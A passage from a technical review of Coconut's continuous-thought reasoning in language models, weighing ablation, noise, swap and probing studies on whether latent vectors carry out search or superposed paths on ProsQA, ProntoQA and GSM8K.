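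The original comparison is fair to the text model in one respect, because both models learned from the same shortest paths and neither saw examples of searches. Coconut still scored far higher, so it made better use of the data. But the text model had to choose its route before searching, and Coconut could have beaten it by a large margin even if the vectors did nothing, as long as the rest of Coconut's training taught GPT-2 a better way to get from the question to the answer.

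## Do the models need their continuous thoughts to answer?

Coconut's continuous thoughts help less on ProsQA, where it does better than written reasoning, than on GSM8K, where it does worse. On ProsQA, a fine-tuned Coconut model does about as well without them. On GSM8K, GPT-2 needs them, while Llama-3.2-1B seems to gain only a few points from them.

Researchers have tested whether models need their continuous thoughts in two ways. Some trained comparison models without continuous thoughts, which measures how much the thoughts add. Others removed or damaged the continuous thoughts in a trained Coconut model, which measures how far that model relies on them. The results can differ because a model may learn to rely on its continuous thoughts for something that another model can do without them.

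### Training without the vectors

Hao and colleagues trained several GPT-2 models that, like Coconut, write no steps at test time:

| Set-up | GSM8K (%) | ProntoQA (%) | ProsQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5 ± 0.5 | 93.8 ± 0.7 | 76.7 ± 1.0 |
| Pause tokens | 16.4 ± 1.8 | 77.7 ± 21.0 | 75.9 ± 0.7 |
| iCoT | 30.0 | 99.8 ± 0.3 | 98.2 ± 0.3 |
| Coconut | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 99.8 ± 0.2 | 97.0 ± 0.3 |
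| Coconut without curriculum | 14.4 ± 0.8 | 52.4 ± 0.4 | 76.1 ± 0.2 |
| Coconut without thoughts | 21.6 ± 0.5 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 95.5 ± 1.1 |
| Pause-token control | 24.1 ± 0.7 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 96.6 ± 0.8 |

On ProsQA, Coconut beat its pause-token control by 0.4 points, or two questions out of 500. A model trained with the same curriculum but without continuous thoughts or pause tokens still reached 95.5%, and iCoT, which also answers immediately, scored highest. When Hao and colleagues kept the continuous thoughts but dropped the curriculum, accuracy fell to 76.1%, slightly below the direct-answer baseline. Coconut beat that baseline by 20.3 points, and the curriculum alone accounts for 18.8 of them.

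Coconut's advantage over written reasoning in the original ProsQA result comes mostly from its training. Written reasoning scored 77.5%, and every model that learned from gradually shortened solutions beat it by at least 18 points, with or without continuous thoughts.

ProntoQA follows the same pattern. Surprisingly, though, Coconut without the curriculum scored 52.4%, barely above guessing, while a model that answered directly scored 93.8%. Six vectors that a model hasn't learned to use can apparently lower its accuracy substantially. The plain pause-token score has an error of 21 points, so that average is unreliable.

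On GSM8K, the continuous thoughts do improve accuracy. Direct answers scored 16.5%. The curriculum raised accuracy to 21.6%, filler tokens to 24.1%, and feeding the hidden state back to 34.1%. That last step added 10 points, or about 132 of the 1,319 test problems, which is more than half of Coconut's gain over direct answers. Hao and colleagues also found that accuracy rose steadily as the number of continuous thoughts per deleted step increased from zero to two. With three, accuracy dipped slightly and varied more, which they attribute to a spike in the training loss when training added three vectors at once.

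Even this gain depends on the baseline. iCoT also has no continuous thoughts, and it scored 30.0% on GSM8K, according to the original iCoT paper, from which Hao and colleagues took the figure. That is 8.4 points above their own curriculum without thoughts and only 4.1 below Coconut. They suggest that iCoT is easier to train because it deletes one token at a time and uses a few other tricks. A more gradual curriculum might therefore recover much of what the continuous thoughts seem to contribute, but Hao and colleagues did not test this by training Coconut on iCoT's schedule.

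Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the controls score well on the two logic tests. They infer that computing capacity may not limit the model on these tests, while GSM8K demands more of it. That seems reasonable, but it weakens ProsQA as evidence for their main explanation. If GPT-2 gets 95.5% without the vectors, a score of 97.0% with them can't show that the vectors carry out a search.

### Removing the vectors from a trained model

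Coconut might still use its continuous thoughts on ProsQA, while the control models reach the same answers another way. To check, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues deleted the continuous thoughts from fine-tuned Coconut models at test time. They scored each model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers, so garbled text couldn't lower its score.

| Model | With continuous thoughts (%) | Without (%) |
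|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The largest loss is one percentage point, or three of the 300 validation questions. Each row comes from a single training run, but the results are similar across the four models. In contrast, most of the small models trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA lose much of their accuracy without the vectors.

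Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed the vectors more gradually, and on all three tests. They inserted the end marker after zero, one, two, three, four or five continuous thoughts, which made the model answer early, and compared each early answer with the one it gave after all six. They did the same to written reasoning by cutting the solution short after a whole step. The table shows how much of its reasoning the average question needed before the answer stopped changing:

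| Model | Test | Written reasoning (%) | Coconut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | GSM8K | 99.3 | 69.0 |
| | ProntoQA | 47.1 | 0.1 |
| | ProsQA | 97.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 90.6 | 22.5 |
| | ProntoQA | 54.7 | 0.0 |
| | ProsQA | 74.7 | 0.0 |

On every ProsQA question, GPT-2 gave the same answer with no continuous thoughts as it did with six. The probability it gave its eventual answer also stayed close to 1 on average, however many continuous thoughts it had, so they didn't make it more confident either.

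On GSM8K, by contrast, GPT-2's answer settled after about four of the six vectors on average, and Llama's after one or two. Both models still used less of their reasoning than the text models did. These figures measure only whether the answer changes, not whether it's right, so a model whose answer settled early could have solved the problem quickly or got stuck on a mistake.

In the original paper, accuracy rose as Hao and colleagues allowed Coconut more continuous thoughts, which seems to conflict with the ProsQA result. But their experiment also varied how much the model wrote, because a model with fewer continuous thoughts had to write the remaining steps as text. With none, it wrote the whole path, which GPT-2 does badly on ProsQA. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think Hao and colleagues would have found no such effect if they had made the model answer immediately.

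Deleting vectors also shortens the input, which could disrupt a model that normally uses six. Dilgren and Wiegreffe avoided this problem by keeping all six positions and filling each one with the average vector for that position, computed over the validation questions. An average vector resembles the ones the model normally uses but contains no information about the specific question. Accuracy on both logic tests didn't change at all for either GPT-2 or Llama.

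With the average vectors, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell 5.8 points, from 35.7% to 29.9%, almost exactly what the same base model scored when trained to answer directly (30.1%). GPT-2 fell 26.0 points, from 33.1% to 7.1%, well below its direct-answer score of 16.8%. GPT-2 had come to depend so heavily on its vectors that, without good ones, it did worse than a model that had never had any. The 26-point drop overstates how much the vectors add, because the pause-token control reached 24.1% with no feedback. The 10-point gap between Coconut and that control is a better estimate.

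### Damaged and swapped vectors

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, added random noise to the vectors. They shifted each of the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 vector by a random amount with a standard deviation of 100. The vectors have an average length of about 24, so the noise was more than 100 times as large as the vector. They describe adding it to "the latent token", which leaves unclear whether they corrupted one continuous thought or all six. For written reasoning, they added the same noise to the last token before the answer.

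| Model | Method | GSM8K, clean → noisy (%) | ProsQA, clean → noisy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Coconut | 34.09 → 3.79 | 97.80 → 89.00 |
| | Written reasoning | 43.56 → 0.08 | 81.00 → 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 36.97 → 20.61 | 99.40 → 99.40 |
| | Written reasoning | 61.74 → 0.03 | 90.60 → 0.40 |

The Coconut rows are consistent with the other tests. Noise severely reduces GPT-2's arithmetic accuracy but lowers its ProsQA score by only 8.8 points, and it has no effect on Llama's ProsQA score.

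Cui and colleagues also compare Coconut with written reasoning, but that test is much weaker. ProsQA offers two choices, so a model that lost all its reasoning but still picked an option would get about half the questions right. GPT-2, the text model, got none right, most likely because the noise stopped it from producing a usable answer. If so, the near-zero scores don't measure how much it relied on its written steps.

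Some of Coconut's losses may have the same cause. With noise, Coconut scores 3.79% on GSM8K, far below what GPT-2 gets by answering directly, so the noise did more than erase information. The same is probably true of the 8.8-point loss on ProsQA, since replacing the vectors with averages did not lower the score there.

Cui and colleagues also looked at which tokens the model attends to most when it writes its answer. In a ProsQA example, leaving out the most-attended token, a common artefact in these models, the next most-attended tokens all came from the question. In a GSM8K example, most were continuous thoughts. These are single examples, and heavy attention to a token doesn't prove that the answer depends on it, but they agree with the removal tests.

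Zhang and colleagues used a milder intervention: they swapped continuous thoughts between questions, so that each question got vectors the model had produced for a different one. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and swapped written steps in the same way.

| Model | Written reasoning, own → swapped (%) | Coconut, own → swapped (%) |
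|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 60.9 → 61.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 39.7 → 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.4 → 71.0 |

Swapping in written steps from another source reduced two of the models to about the level of guessing, but doing the same with continuous thoughts lowered no model's accuracy by more than 3.4 points. Swapping the continuous thoughts did change between 8% and 23% of the answers, but it had little effect on overall accuracy.

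I wouldn't put too much weight on this experiment, however.

The four models were trained with Coconut on ProntoQA, not on exam questions, so there is no particular reason to expect that they learned to use the vectors for MMLU. A written chain can also state its conclusion outright, and the model may then copy a wrong answer from a swapped chain. The removal tests on ProsQA avoid both problems.

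### One model, three ways of answering

To separate the value of the vectors from the value of training on written solutions, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that can answer in any of three ways: directly, through continuous thoughts, or through written steps. Markers after the question tell the model which mode to use. The training loss adds up the losses for the three modes, with equal weights:

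$$L = L_{\text{continuous}} + L_{\text{written}} + L_{\text{direct}}$$

All three modes therefore share the same weights and the same training data. In each cell below, the first score comes from a model trained for that method alone and the second from the three-mode model:

| Model | Test | Direct answer (%) | Coconut (%) | Written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | GSM8K | 16.8 → 22.4 | 33.1 → 22.1 | 41.6 → 41.3 |
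| | ProntoQA | 87.9 → 100.0 | 99.0 → 100.0 | 99.3 → 100.0 |
| | ProsQA | 76.0 → 94.2 | 98.0 → 94.2 | 74.2 → 88.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 30.1 → 29.2 | 35.7 → 30.1 | 59.4 → 59.4 |
| | ProntoQA | 99.8 → 94.9 | 98.8 → 94.9 | 99.6 → 94.6 |
| | ProsQA | 87.8 → 99.8 | 97.6 → 99.8 | 95.2 → 98.4 |

On ProsQA, GPT-2's direct answers improved by 18.2 points because the same weights had also learned from written solutions. This brought them level with Coconut and six points ahead of written reasoning. Llama's direct answers also drew level with Coconut. Like the original controls, these results show that GPT-2 can learn to answer ProsQA questions directly, but only if it trains on more than questions and answers.

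Written reasoning also improved by 14 points on ProsQA, though the model still writes its steps the same way at test time. Some of the text model's poor performance in the original comparison therefore comes from how it was trained.

The GSM8K result is harder to reconcile with the other tests. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2's Coconut and direct-answer modes separately, Coconut was 16.3 points more accurate, but in the three-mode model it was 0.3 points less accurate. The three-mode result alone would suggest that the vectors contribute nothing to arithmetic, but Hao and colleagues found a 10-point benefit over filler tokens, and GPT-2's accuracy collapsed when Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced its vectors with averages.

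Most of the lead disappeared because Coconut fell by 11.0 points, while direct answers rose by 5.6. One plausible explanation is that learning to answer directly made the vectors less necessary. The direct-answer loss trains the model to have its best answer ready by the end of the question. Once it can do that, it can give the same answer in Coconut mode, so training does less to make the vectors useful. The two modes' nearly identical scores fit this explanation. A general lack of capacity in a small model fits less well, because written reasoning kept almost all of its accuracy.

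The choice of checkpoint may have contributed. Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept the version with the best harmonic mean across the three modes, which may not be the one with the best Coconut score. They don't report how the three-mode model performs when averages replace its vectors. If its GSM8K score stayed at about 22%, that would support the idea that the Coconut mode had fallen back on direct answering.

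On this reading, the results are consistent because GPT-2 learns to use continuous thoughts for arithmetic when it is trained only for Coconut, but not when training also gives it an easier way to answer. Without useful vectors, GPT-2 can still reach 21.6% on GSM8K with the curriculum alone, 22.4% with direct answers in the three-mode model and 24.1% with filler tokens.

In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's runs, the continuous thoughts never added much to Llama-3.2-1B's arithmetic, so there is less to reconcile for this model. Coconut beat the direct answer by 5.6 points in separate training and by 0.9 points in the three-mode model, and using average vectors lowered its accuracy by 5.8 points.

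### How a model could solve ProsQA in one pass

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model works out the answer as it reads the question and then copies it through the continuous thoughts. They call this a shortcut, which can mean either that the model doesn't need its continuous thoughts or that it relies on some superficial clue instead of reasoning. The removal tests support the first meaning well, but the second is much less certain.

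Models trained with Coconut can pick up superficial clues. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on a version of MMLU in which about 75% of the correct answers were option C, then tested it on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the options. About 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% for a model trained on balanced data.

The effect was stronger on HotpotQA, a set of open-ended questions that require several facts. In training, a passage related to the correct answer, but not stating it, preceded each question. The resulting model scored almost 100% when the test passage pointed to the right answer, 13% without a passage, and nearly zero when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

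Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut encourages shortcuts, partly because of how the model's errors changed during training. After the first epoch, when the model still wrote all its steps, the planted passage accounted for about 20% of its errors. From the second epoch, when the model began using continuous thoughts, the passage accounted for nearly all of them. But by then the model had also had twice as much training on misleading data. Any model might learn that the passage gives away the answer, and they report no model trained on the same data with written reasoning or direct answers. These tests also don't involve ProsQA, so they don't show whether it contains a similar clue.

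ProntoQA does contain a shortcut. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a solver can get through every question by moving, at each fork, to the category that leads to the most other categories. For instance, Stella is a brimpus and a zumpus. Brimpus leads only to impus, while zumpus leads to grimpus and gorpus, so the solver moves to zumpus. It then moves to gorpus, rompus, yumpus and lorpus, which is the correct path to "floral". Categories with more onward links also appear more often in the text, so a model could follow the path largely by counting words.

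Stella's question has an even simpler solution. Only two statements mention the property: "Every lorpus is floral" and "Dumpuses are not floral". Lorpus appears in four statements and dumpus in only that one, so a model could guess that the lorpus rule applies without tracing any path. The same shortcut works on the ProntoQA example that Dilgren and Wiegreffe print, though they don't test how often it works across the whole set.

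Counting shouldn't work as well on ProsQA, because Tom and Alex have balanced families. If the question asked about Alex instead, the answer would change from lempus to scrompus even though the 23 statements stayed the same. A model therefore has to connect the name in the question with one of the options.

A model might still be able to pick the right answer by its depth in the graph. The ProsQA solutions have three to six steps, but the published procedure doesn't set a minimum. If Hao and colleagues screened out short paths to the right answer but not to the wrong one, right answers would tend to lie deeper. None of these papers reports the simple check of hiding the name and seeing whether a trained model still beats 50%.

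The model also quite possibly does the intended search inside its layers rather than in continuous thoughts. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and the longest ProsQA solution has six steps. By the end of the question, the model can draw on every statement, so successive layers could trace an option back from lempus to brimpus to terpus to Tom. It could shorten the search by working from both ends, since one step forward from Tom gives terpus, one step back from lempus gives brimpus, and the statement "Every terpus is a brimpus" joins them. It could also trace scrompus back to Alex and rule it out.

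That would be real multi-step reasoning done before the first continuous thought, and the removal tests can't distinguish it from the use of a superficial clue. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues accept that their models may have internalised the steps this way, and propose tracing the network's circuits to find out.

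## Do the continuous thoughts hold several paths at once?

When researchers decode a fine-tuned GPT-2's continuous thoughts on ProsQA, they mostly find the final answer from the start. Some small models trained from random weights on only this task do seem to keep several candidate categories in one vector. Hao and colleagues' explanation for their 97% score therefore fits these small models better than the fine-tuned GPT-2 that achieved it.

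### The evidence from Alex's question

Hao and colleagues illustrated their explanation with the question about Alex, who has four possible first steps, including lempus. They again made Coconut switch to text, after one or two continuous thoughts, and looked at how likely it was to name each category next. GPT-2 splits an invented name into several tokens, so the probability of a name is a product. Aswal and colleagues, who later repeated the measurement, write it as follows, with the word "Every" already in place:

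$$p(\text{name}) = \prod_i p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{question, thoughts, "Every"}, \text{token}_{<i})$$

After one thought, lempus had the highest probability, at 0.33. After two, rorpus had 0.87, although it follows from one of Alex's other categories and not from lempus. A model that had committed to lempus at the first step could not have reached rorpus at the second, so Hao and colleagues infer that the first thought still held several options.

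Hao and colleagues also looked for this pattern across many questions. They plotted the total probability of the best candidate, the best two and the best three as separate curves, so the gaps between the curves show how much the second and third candidates add. The gaps narrowed from the first thought to the second, which they interpret as a search that starts broad and then focuses. But as Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out, the best candidate generally had most of the probability even after one thought.

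A spread of probabilities isn't strong evidence of a parallel search. Any language model produces one when the next word is uncertain, including a model that writes out its steps. The 0.33 for lempus could reflect a search along several paths or only uncertainty about which one to take. The measurement also relies on text that Hao and colleagues made the model continue. By then GPT-2 has done more computation, with access to the whole question, so the probabilities don't isolate what the continuous thought contains.

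Dilgren and Wiegreffe also point out that the original analysis across questions never identifies the leading candidate. In their own analysis, the leading candidate is the model's final answer. If the same is true in the original analysis, the narrowing gaps reflect the model's increasing confidence in an answer it already has.

This can't be true of Alex's question, where rorpus is an intermediate step, not the answer. The difference may come from the word "Every". It is naturally followed by a category that has its own rule, but the right answer in ProsQA is an end point, which has none. So the prompt could hide an answer that the vector already contains.

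### What fine-tuned models encode

Reading the vectors directly avoids this problem. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the vocabulary readout to the continuous thoughts of a fine-tuned GPT-2 on all 300 validation questions. At each step, they measured how much probability went to the correct next category, its wrong neighbors, the final answer and everything else. In Tom's question, for example, terpus is the correct first step, dumpus is a wrong neighbor and lempus is the answer. A breadth-first search explores a graph level by level and keeps every node it reaches, so it should begin with both terpus and dumpus.

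The final answer had the largest share from the first position onwards, and the result was similar for questions with three, four and five steps. In the text model, which the team tested on 50 of the same questions, the final answer had the largest share only at the last step.

The team also measured entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many words and close to zero when one word has nearly all of it. At the text model's positions, entropy started high in the early layers and fell by the eighth or ninth. At Coconut's positions, it was low in every layer, so there was little sign of competing options.

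The continuous thoughts may matter for a few questions, since GPT-2 answered 17 of the 500 test questions correctly only with them. On these questions, the final answer had only about 25% to 35% of the probability, so it wasn't fixed in advance. But about 70% went to the "everything else" group, which doesn't look like a search along several branches either.

A vector might contain a second, weaker candidate that the readout misses or barely shows. The readout detects only what resembles a single token, and the softmax exaggerates differences in score, so a candidate scoring three points below the leader gets about a twentieth of the leader's probability.

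Aswal and colleagues tested whether Hao and colleagues' measurement gives a different result when a model has no continuous thoughts. They repeated it on 182 to 486 questions at each depth, leaving out the deepest levels because too few graphs extend that far. Coconut reproduced the original pattern. As the number of thoughts increased, the correct candidates gained probability and the spread narrowed.

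The pause-token control showed the same pattern as Coconut, even though it never feeds a vector back. On Llama-3.2-1B, the pattern was arguably clearer in the control. The shared curriculum probably explains why both models show it, because it teaches them to name a category at about the right depth, and deeper categories are easier to judge anyway. A model can therefore appear to narrow down a search without using feedback.

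The probabilities also show little competition between branches. In Aswal and colleagues' results, the total probability of all candidates stayed close to that of the correct ones, so the wrong candidates never had much. If the thoughts held several branches in superposition, meaning as a weighted sum in one vector, the wrong candidates should have a noticeable share, at least early on.

Two further tests on the same GPT-2 models agree with the readouts. In one, Aswal and colleagues ran the model on a question with a different answer, then restored internal states from the original question to see which would bring back the original output. Restoring the states at the question's tokens worked well, but restoring those at the continuous thoughts had no effect. In the other, they tried to predict each thought from earlier ones. On ProsQA, no fitted formula did meaningfully better than copying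 the previous thought. The thoughts barely changed after the first, whereas in a search they should change at every step, as it moves from terpus to brimpus to lempus.

The vectors can still influence the answer, though. When the team greatly amplified the directions that most affect the loss, the model changed its answers more often than when they amplified random directions. But this was an extreme intervention, and it doesn't show that the vectors carry out a search in normal use.

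Larson (2026), in *The Gradient Does Not See Rank*, looked for parallel paths in the structure of the vectors. Larson modified CODI, another method for training continuous thoughts, so that each thought passed through a 16 × 16 matrix. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent components needed to build it. If each component carried a separate path, cutting the matrix down to one component should lower accuracy on ProsQA, but it changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Three training runs also ended with effective ranks of about 4, 12 and 13 but similar accuracies, from 78.9% to 82.8%.

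A control experiment makes this result hard to interpret. Larson applied the same operation to ordinary fine-tuned GPT-2 models with no continuous thoughts, and their accuracy hardly changed either. The stable accuracy could mean that rank doesn't affect the answers, or that nothing at those positions does. Larson also acknowledges that a low-rank matrix could represent several paths. The modified model averaged 81.0%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning at 81.8%, so it had no advantage that superposition could explain.

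### Small models trained from scratch

The best evidence for superposition comes from much smaller networks. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from random weights on ProsQA questions with three or four steps, and gave every category its own token. With Coconut, the model answered almost every question correctly, compared with about 75% for both written reasoning and direct answers. A 12-layer model using written reasoning reached only 83%.

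In the two-layer transformer that Zhu and colleagues construct for their proof about reachable nodes, each thought is an equal mix of every node reachable so far. To compare this with the trained model, the team measured the attention from each thought to each statement in the question, meaning how strongly the model draws on that statement when it computes the thought. The figures below are averages per statement, summed over the model's attention heads (the components that do this lookup), so they can exceed 1. The frontier is the set of nodes the search has just reached.

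| Statements that start from | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A node not yet reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Any reachable node | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| A frontier node | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| A frontier node, on the path given in training | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

At the first step, a reachable statement got about 50 times as much attention as an unreachable one. By the fourth step, it got little more than twice as much, and most of the attention went to the path to the answer. Zhu and colleagues also compared the thoughts with the node embeddings and found a similar pattern. The thoughts were more similar to reachable nodes than to unreachable ones, more similar still to frontier nodes, and most similar to nodes on the training path.

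The model therefore weights its options very unequally, unlike the even mix in the theory. That could improve the search, since less effort goes to unpromising branches. It also means that evidence that the vector holds several nodes at the start doesn't show that the model keeps them all to the end.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained similar models and also found mixed thoughts. At the intermediate steps, the correct next category had the largest share, but its wrong neighbors still had a substantial one. The two-layer model was 94.5% accurate with the continuous thoughts and 13.8% accurate without them.

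The scoring rule may explain why accuracy was only 13.8%, when guessing between the two options would give 50%. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues scored their fine-tuned models by comparing the probabilities of the two options, but they don't state the rule for the models trained from scratch. If they used the same rule, removing the thoughts made the model prefer the wrong option 86% of the time, which seems unlikely. Zhu and colleagues take the most probable token in the vocabulary as the answer. Under that rule, a model can also fail by naming a category that isn't one of the options, which is quite likely if it always had continuous thoughts in training and now has to answer without them.

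So the 80.7-point drop probably exaggerates how much the thoughts contribute. Three separately seeded runs of the two-layer model averaged 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without, still below guessing. The gap of about 25 points between Coconut and direct answers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment is a more useful estimate, because that direct-answer model learned to work without thoughts. But some of that gap may come from staged training, which only Coconut had. In GPT-2, staged training alone produced nearly all of a similar gap, and neither team reports a pause-token control for these small models.

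### Width and depth

If one vector has to represent many nodes distinctly, it should need many numbers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this by varying the width of their models, which is the length of each vector. With two layers, accuracy rose from 67.1% at a width of 128 to 75.4% at 256, 91.6% at 384 and 96.7% at 768. Extra layers didn't make up for a narrow vector. At a width of 64, increasing the layers from two to 12 raised accuracy only from 64.9% to 68.3%.

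The team also compared models with about 15 million parameters each, making the vectors narrower as they added layers. The two-layer model scored 96.0% and the 12-layer model 72.4%. They conclude that width matters far more than depth, but their results at a constant width of 768 suggest another reading of that comparison. Each pair gives accuracy with and without continuous thoughts, averaged over three runs:

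| Layers | Constant width of 768 (%) | Equal parameters (%) | Width at equal parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0 / 30.9 | 96.0 / 30.9 | 768 |
| 4 | 96.9 / 33.2 | 91.8 / 39.7 | 544 |
| 8 | 83.4 / 67.9 | 81.6 / 73.2 | 384 |
| 12 | 71.7 / 54.4 | 72.4 / 70.0 | 320 |

The 12-layer model did just as badly with wide vectors as with narrow ones, so the narrower vectors can't explain most of the drop at equal parameter count. The extra layers seem to hurt performance, perhaps because deep networks are harder to train on so little data. The tests at a fixed number of layers are better evidence that width matters.

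The table also bears on whether deeper models need their continuous thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues argue that depth doesn't lead to shortcuts, citing single runs in which a 12-layer model scored 91.2% with thoughts and 34.1% without. But when they repeated the experiment with three seeds, the average gap between accuracy with and without thoughts fell from 65.1 points at two layers to 17.3 at 12. They therefore conclude in their appendix that deeper models can extract the answer without the thoughts. The gap at 12 layers varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 26.8 points, but at eight layers it is steadier, at 15.4 points.

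Readouts from the two- and four-layer models moved through the intermediate categories, while those from the eight- and 12-layer models showed the final answer early, as with the fine-tuned GPT-2.

### Search on deeper graphs

A model that has learned a general search procedure should be able to handle longer paths than it saw in training. In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained five versions of a four-layer transformer from scratch on 400,000 problems with three to six steps, then tested them on problems with seven to 12. One version answered directly, one wrote a proof, one used filler tokens, and two used continuous thoughts. Of those two, one resembled Coconut, and the other had a bottleneck that kept it from looking back at the question when it wrote the answer. Neither saw any intermediate steps in training.

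On problems of familiar length, both continuous-thought models were nearly perfect, and the filler-token model was almost as accurate. The text model was accurate overall but got worse as the number of steps increased. On longer problems, the two continuous-thought models did best, and the bottleneck version was slightly better than the other. The filler-token and direct-answer models did clearly worse, and the text model did worst.

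This is better evidence for feedback than the original ProsQA result, because the filler-token model had the same training data and the same number of extra positions. The comparison with the text model is less even, because that model had to write longer proofs than it had ever written, while the continuous-thought models still ran six thoughts. The text model had also learned only from shortest proofs, so it had no examples of search.

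Cheng and Zhang found that some models relied on surface clues. In graphs built with ProsQA's procedure, the right answer tends to have fewer statements leading into it than the wrong one. When they redirected a few irrelevant statements to reverse this difference, the direct-answer and filler-token models became much less accurate. The text model relied on a similar clue to choose its first step. The continuous-thought models were much less sensitive to either clue.

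So ProsQA contains a shortcut, despite the effort to balance its two families of categories. These tests involved only models trained from scratch, so they don't show whether the fine-tuned GPT-2 models use it. If they do, part of the high scores of Coconut and its pause-token control could come from counting statements.

Cheng and Zhang tested whether the continuous thoughts carried out a search. They swapped the destinations of two statements, which changed the right answer, then inserted one thought from the altered problem into the original run. In a step-by-step search, a change near the start of the path should affect the early thoughts, and a change further along should affect only later ones. This pattern was clear in the bottleneck model, weaker in the version that resembles Coconut, and absent in the filler-token model.

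The team then looked for the responsible parts of the bottleneck model. They kept only eight of its 20 attention heads and feed-forward blocks during the continuous thoughts and replaced the output of the others with averages. The reduced model gave the same answer as the full model on 90.9% of new, longer problems, compared with 55.8% when they kept eight parts at random. One attention head looked up a statement by its first category and retrieved the second, much as a search would go from terpus to brimpus. A later part of the network added the result to the next thought.

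The model uses six thoughts for paths of up to 12 steps, so it doesn't take exactly one step per thought. It also kept its accuracy with five or seven thoughts, while the version closer to Coconut got worse with five.

These experiments are stronger evidence of a forward search than of several paths held in one vector. The swap test follows one path and a matching one that starts elsewhere, so it doesn't require the model to keep rival branches from the same starting point. The longest test problems also have few branches. Each of the two starting points leads to 14 nodes, including itself. A 12-step path uses 13 of them, which leaves only one side node and so requires almost no exploration.

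The model's continuous thoughts give some evidence of parallel search. Problems with similar sets of nodes at a given distance from the start had similar thoughts, and for nodes farther from the start, this similarity appeared in later thoughts. This is a correlation, though, and thoughts that favoured one likely path could produce part of it.

### Why fine-tuned and from-scratch models differ

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute much of the difference to pretraining. Ordinary language training teaches a model to predict one next word, which may make it hard to keep several options in a vector. They fed equal mixtures of random word embeddings into Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Entropy fell sharply in the last layers, but stayed near its maximum in the same network with random weights. The drop grew as pretraining progressed. This matters for Coconut because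 the vector it feeds back comes from the last layer.

The comparison with random weights is weaker than it looks, however. An untrained network spreads its probability over many words, so its high entropy doesn't show that it can hold useful alternatives. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained the small models first on written solutions and then on continuous thoughts, the thoughts stayed mixed and became only slightly more concentrated. Training a model to predict the next word in these solutions evidently doesn't prevent superposition, though pretraining on vast amounts of ordinary text might.

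Depth may also matter. A two-layer model has limited capacity to follow several statements in one pass, so it benefits more from spreading the work over its thoughts than GPT-2 does with its 12 layers. The runs at constant width support this idea, because the deeper models relied less on their thoughts even without pretraining. But those 12-layer models got only 71.7% right, while the fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 99.0% on its version of the task. Depth may allow a model to answer early, and pretraining may help it do so accurately.

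The training objective differs too. In Zhu and colleagues' version, which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also used for their small models, the model runs a number of thoughts and then predicts the next node on the path. It never trains on the rest of the written solution. The vector that produces this prediction appears to be the same one the model later feeds back as a thought, so training directly encourages the thought to resemble possible next nodes. When the model can't yet identify the right branch, it minimises its loss by dividing the probability among the branches, which gives it a mixed vector to feed back. In the original Coconut, an end marker separates the thoughts from the text, so the loss shapes the thoughts less directly.

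Zhu and colleagues also trained a version to predict a randomly chosen frontier node at each step, and it developed much the same search pattern. Models can learn a forward search without such an objective, however, as Cheng and Zhang's did from the answers alone. Those models trained on far more examples than ProsQA provides, which may also be why they did well with vectors of only 256 numbers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' four-layer model scored 66.6% at that width.

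Changing the curriculum can affect a pretrained model as well. Aswal and colleagues trained a GPT-2 Coconut model on examples from other stages 30% of the time. Its probabilities for the candidates fell with depth instead of rising, and its thoughts changed more from step to step. Removing the thoughts lowered its accuracy on ProsQA by 4.2 points, compared with 0.2 for standard Coconut. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained with the same change, removing the thoughts did not lower accuracy, so the effect also depends on the base model.

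The small models' version of the task also made superposition easier. Each category is a single token, so a vector can hold several candidates by adding their embeddings. GPT-2 splits each invented name into several tokens, so it has no single embedding for "lempus" to add to one for "dumpus". The simplified questions also take only three or four steps, while ProsQA questions take up to six.

The fine-tuned GPT-2 and the two-layer models differ in pretraining, depth, objective and task, so we can't tell from comparing their thoughts which factor matters most. A more direct test would be to train a pretrained GPT-2 on the simplified task and objective, and a randomly initialized GPT-2 on the original ones.

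## Why do continuous thoughts trail written steps on arithmetic?

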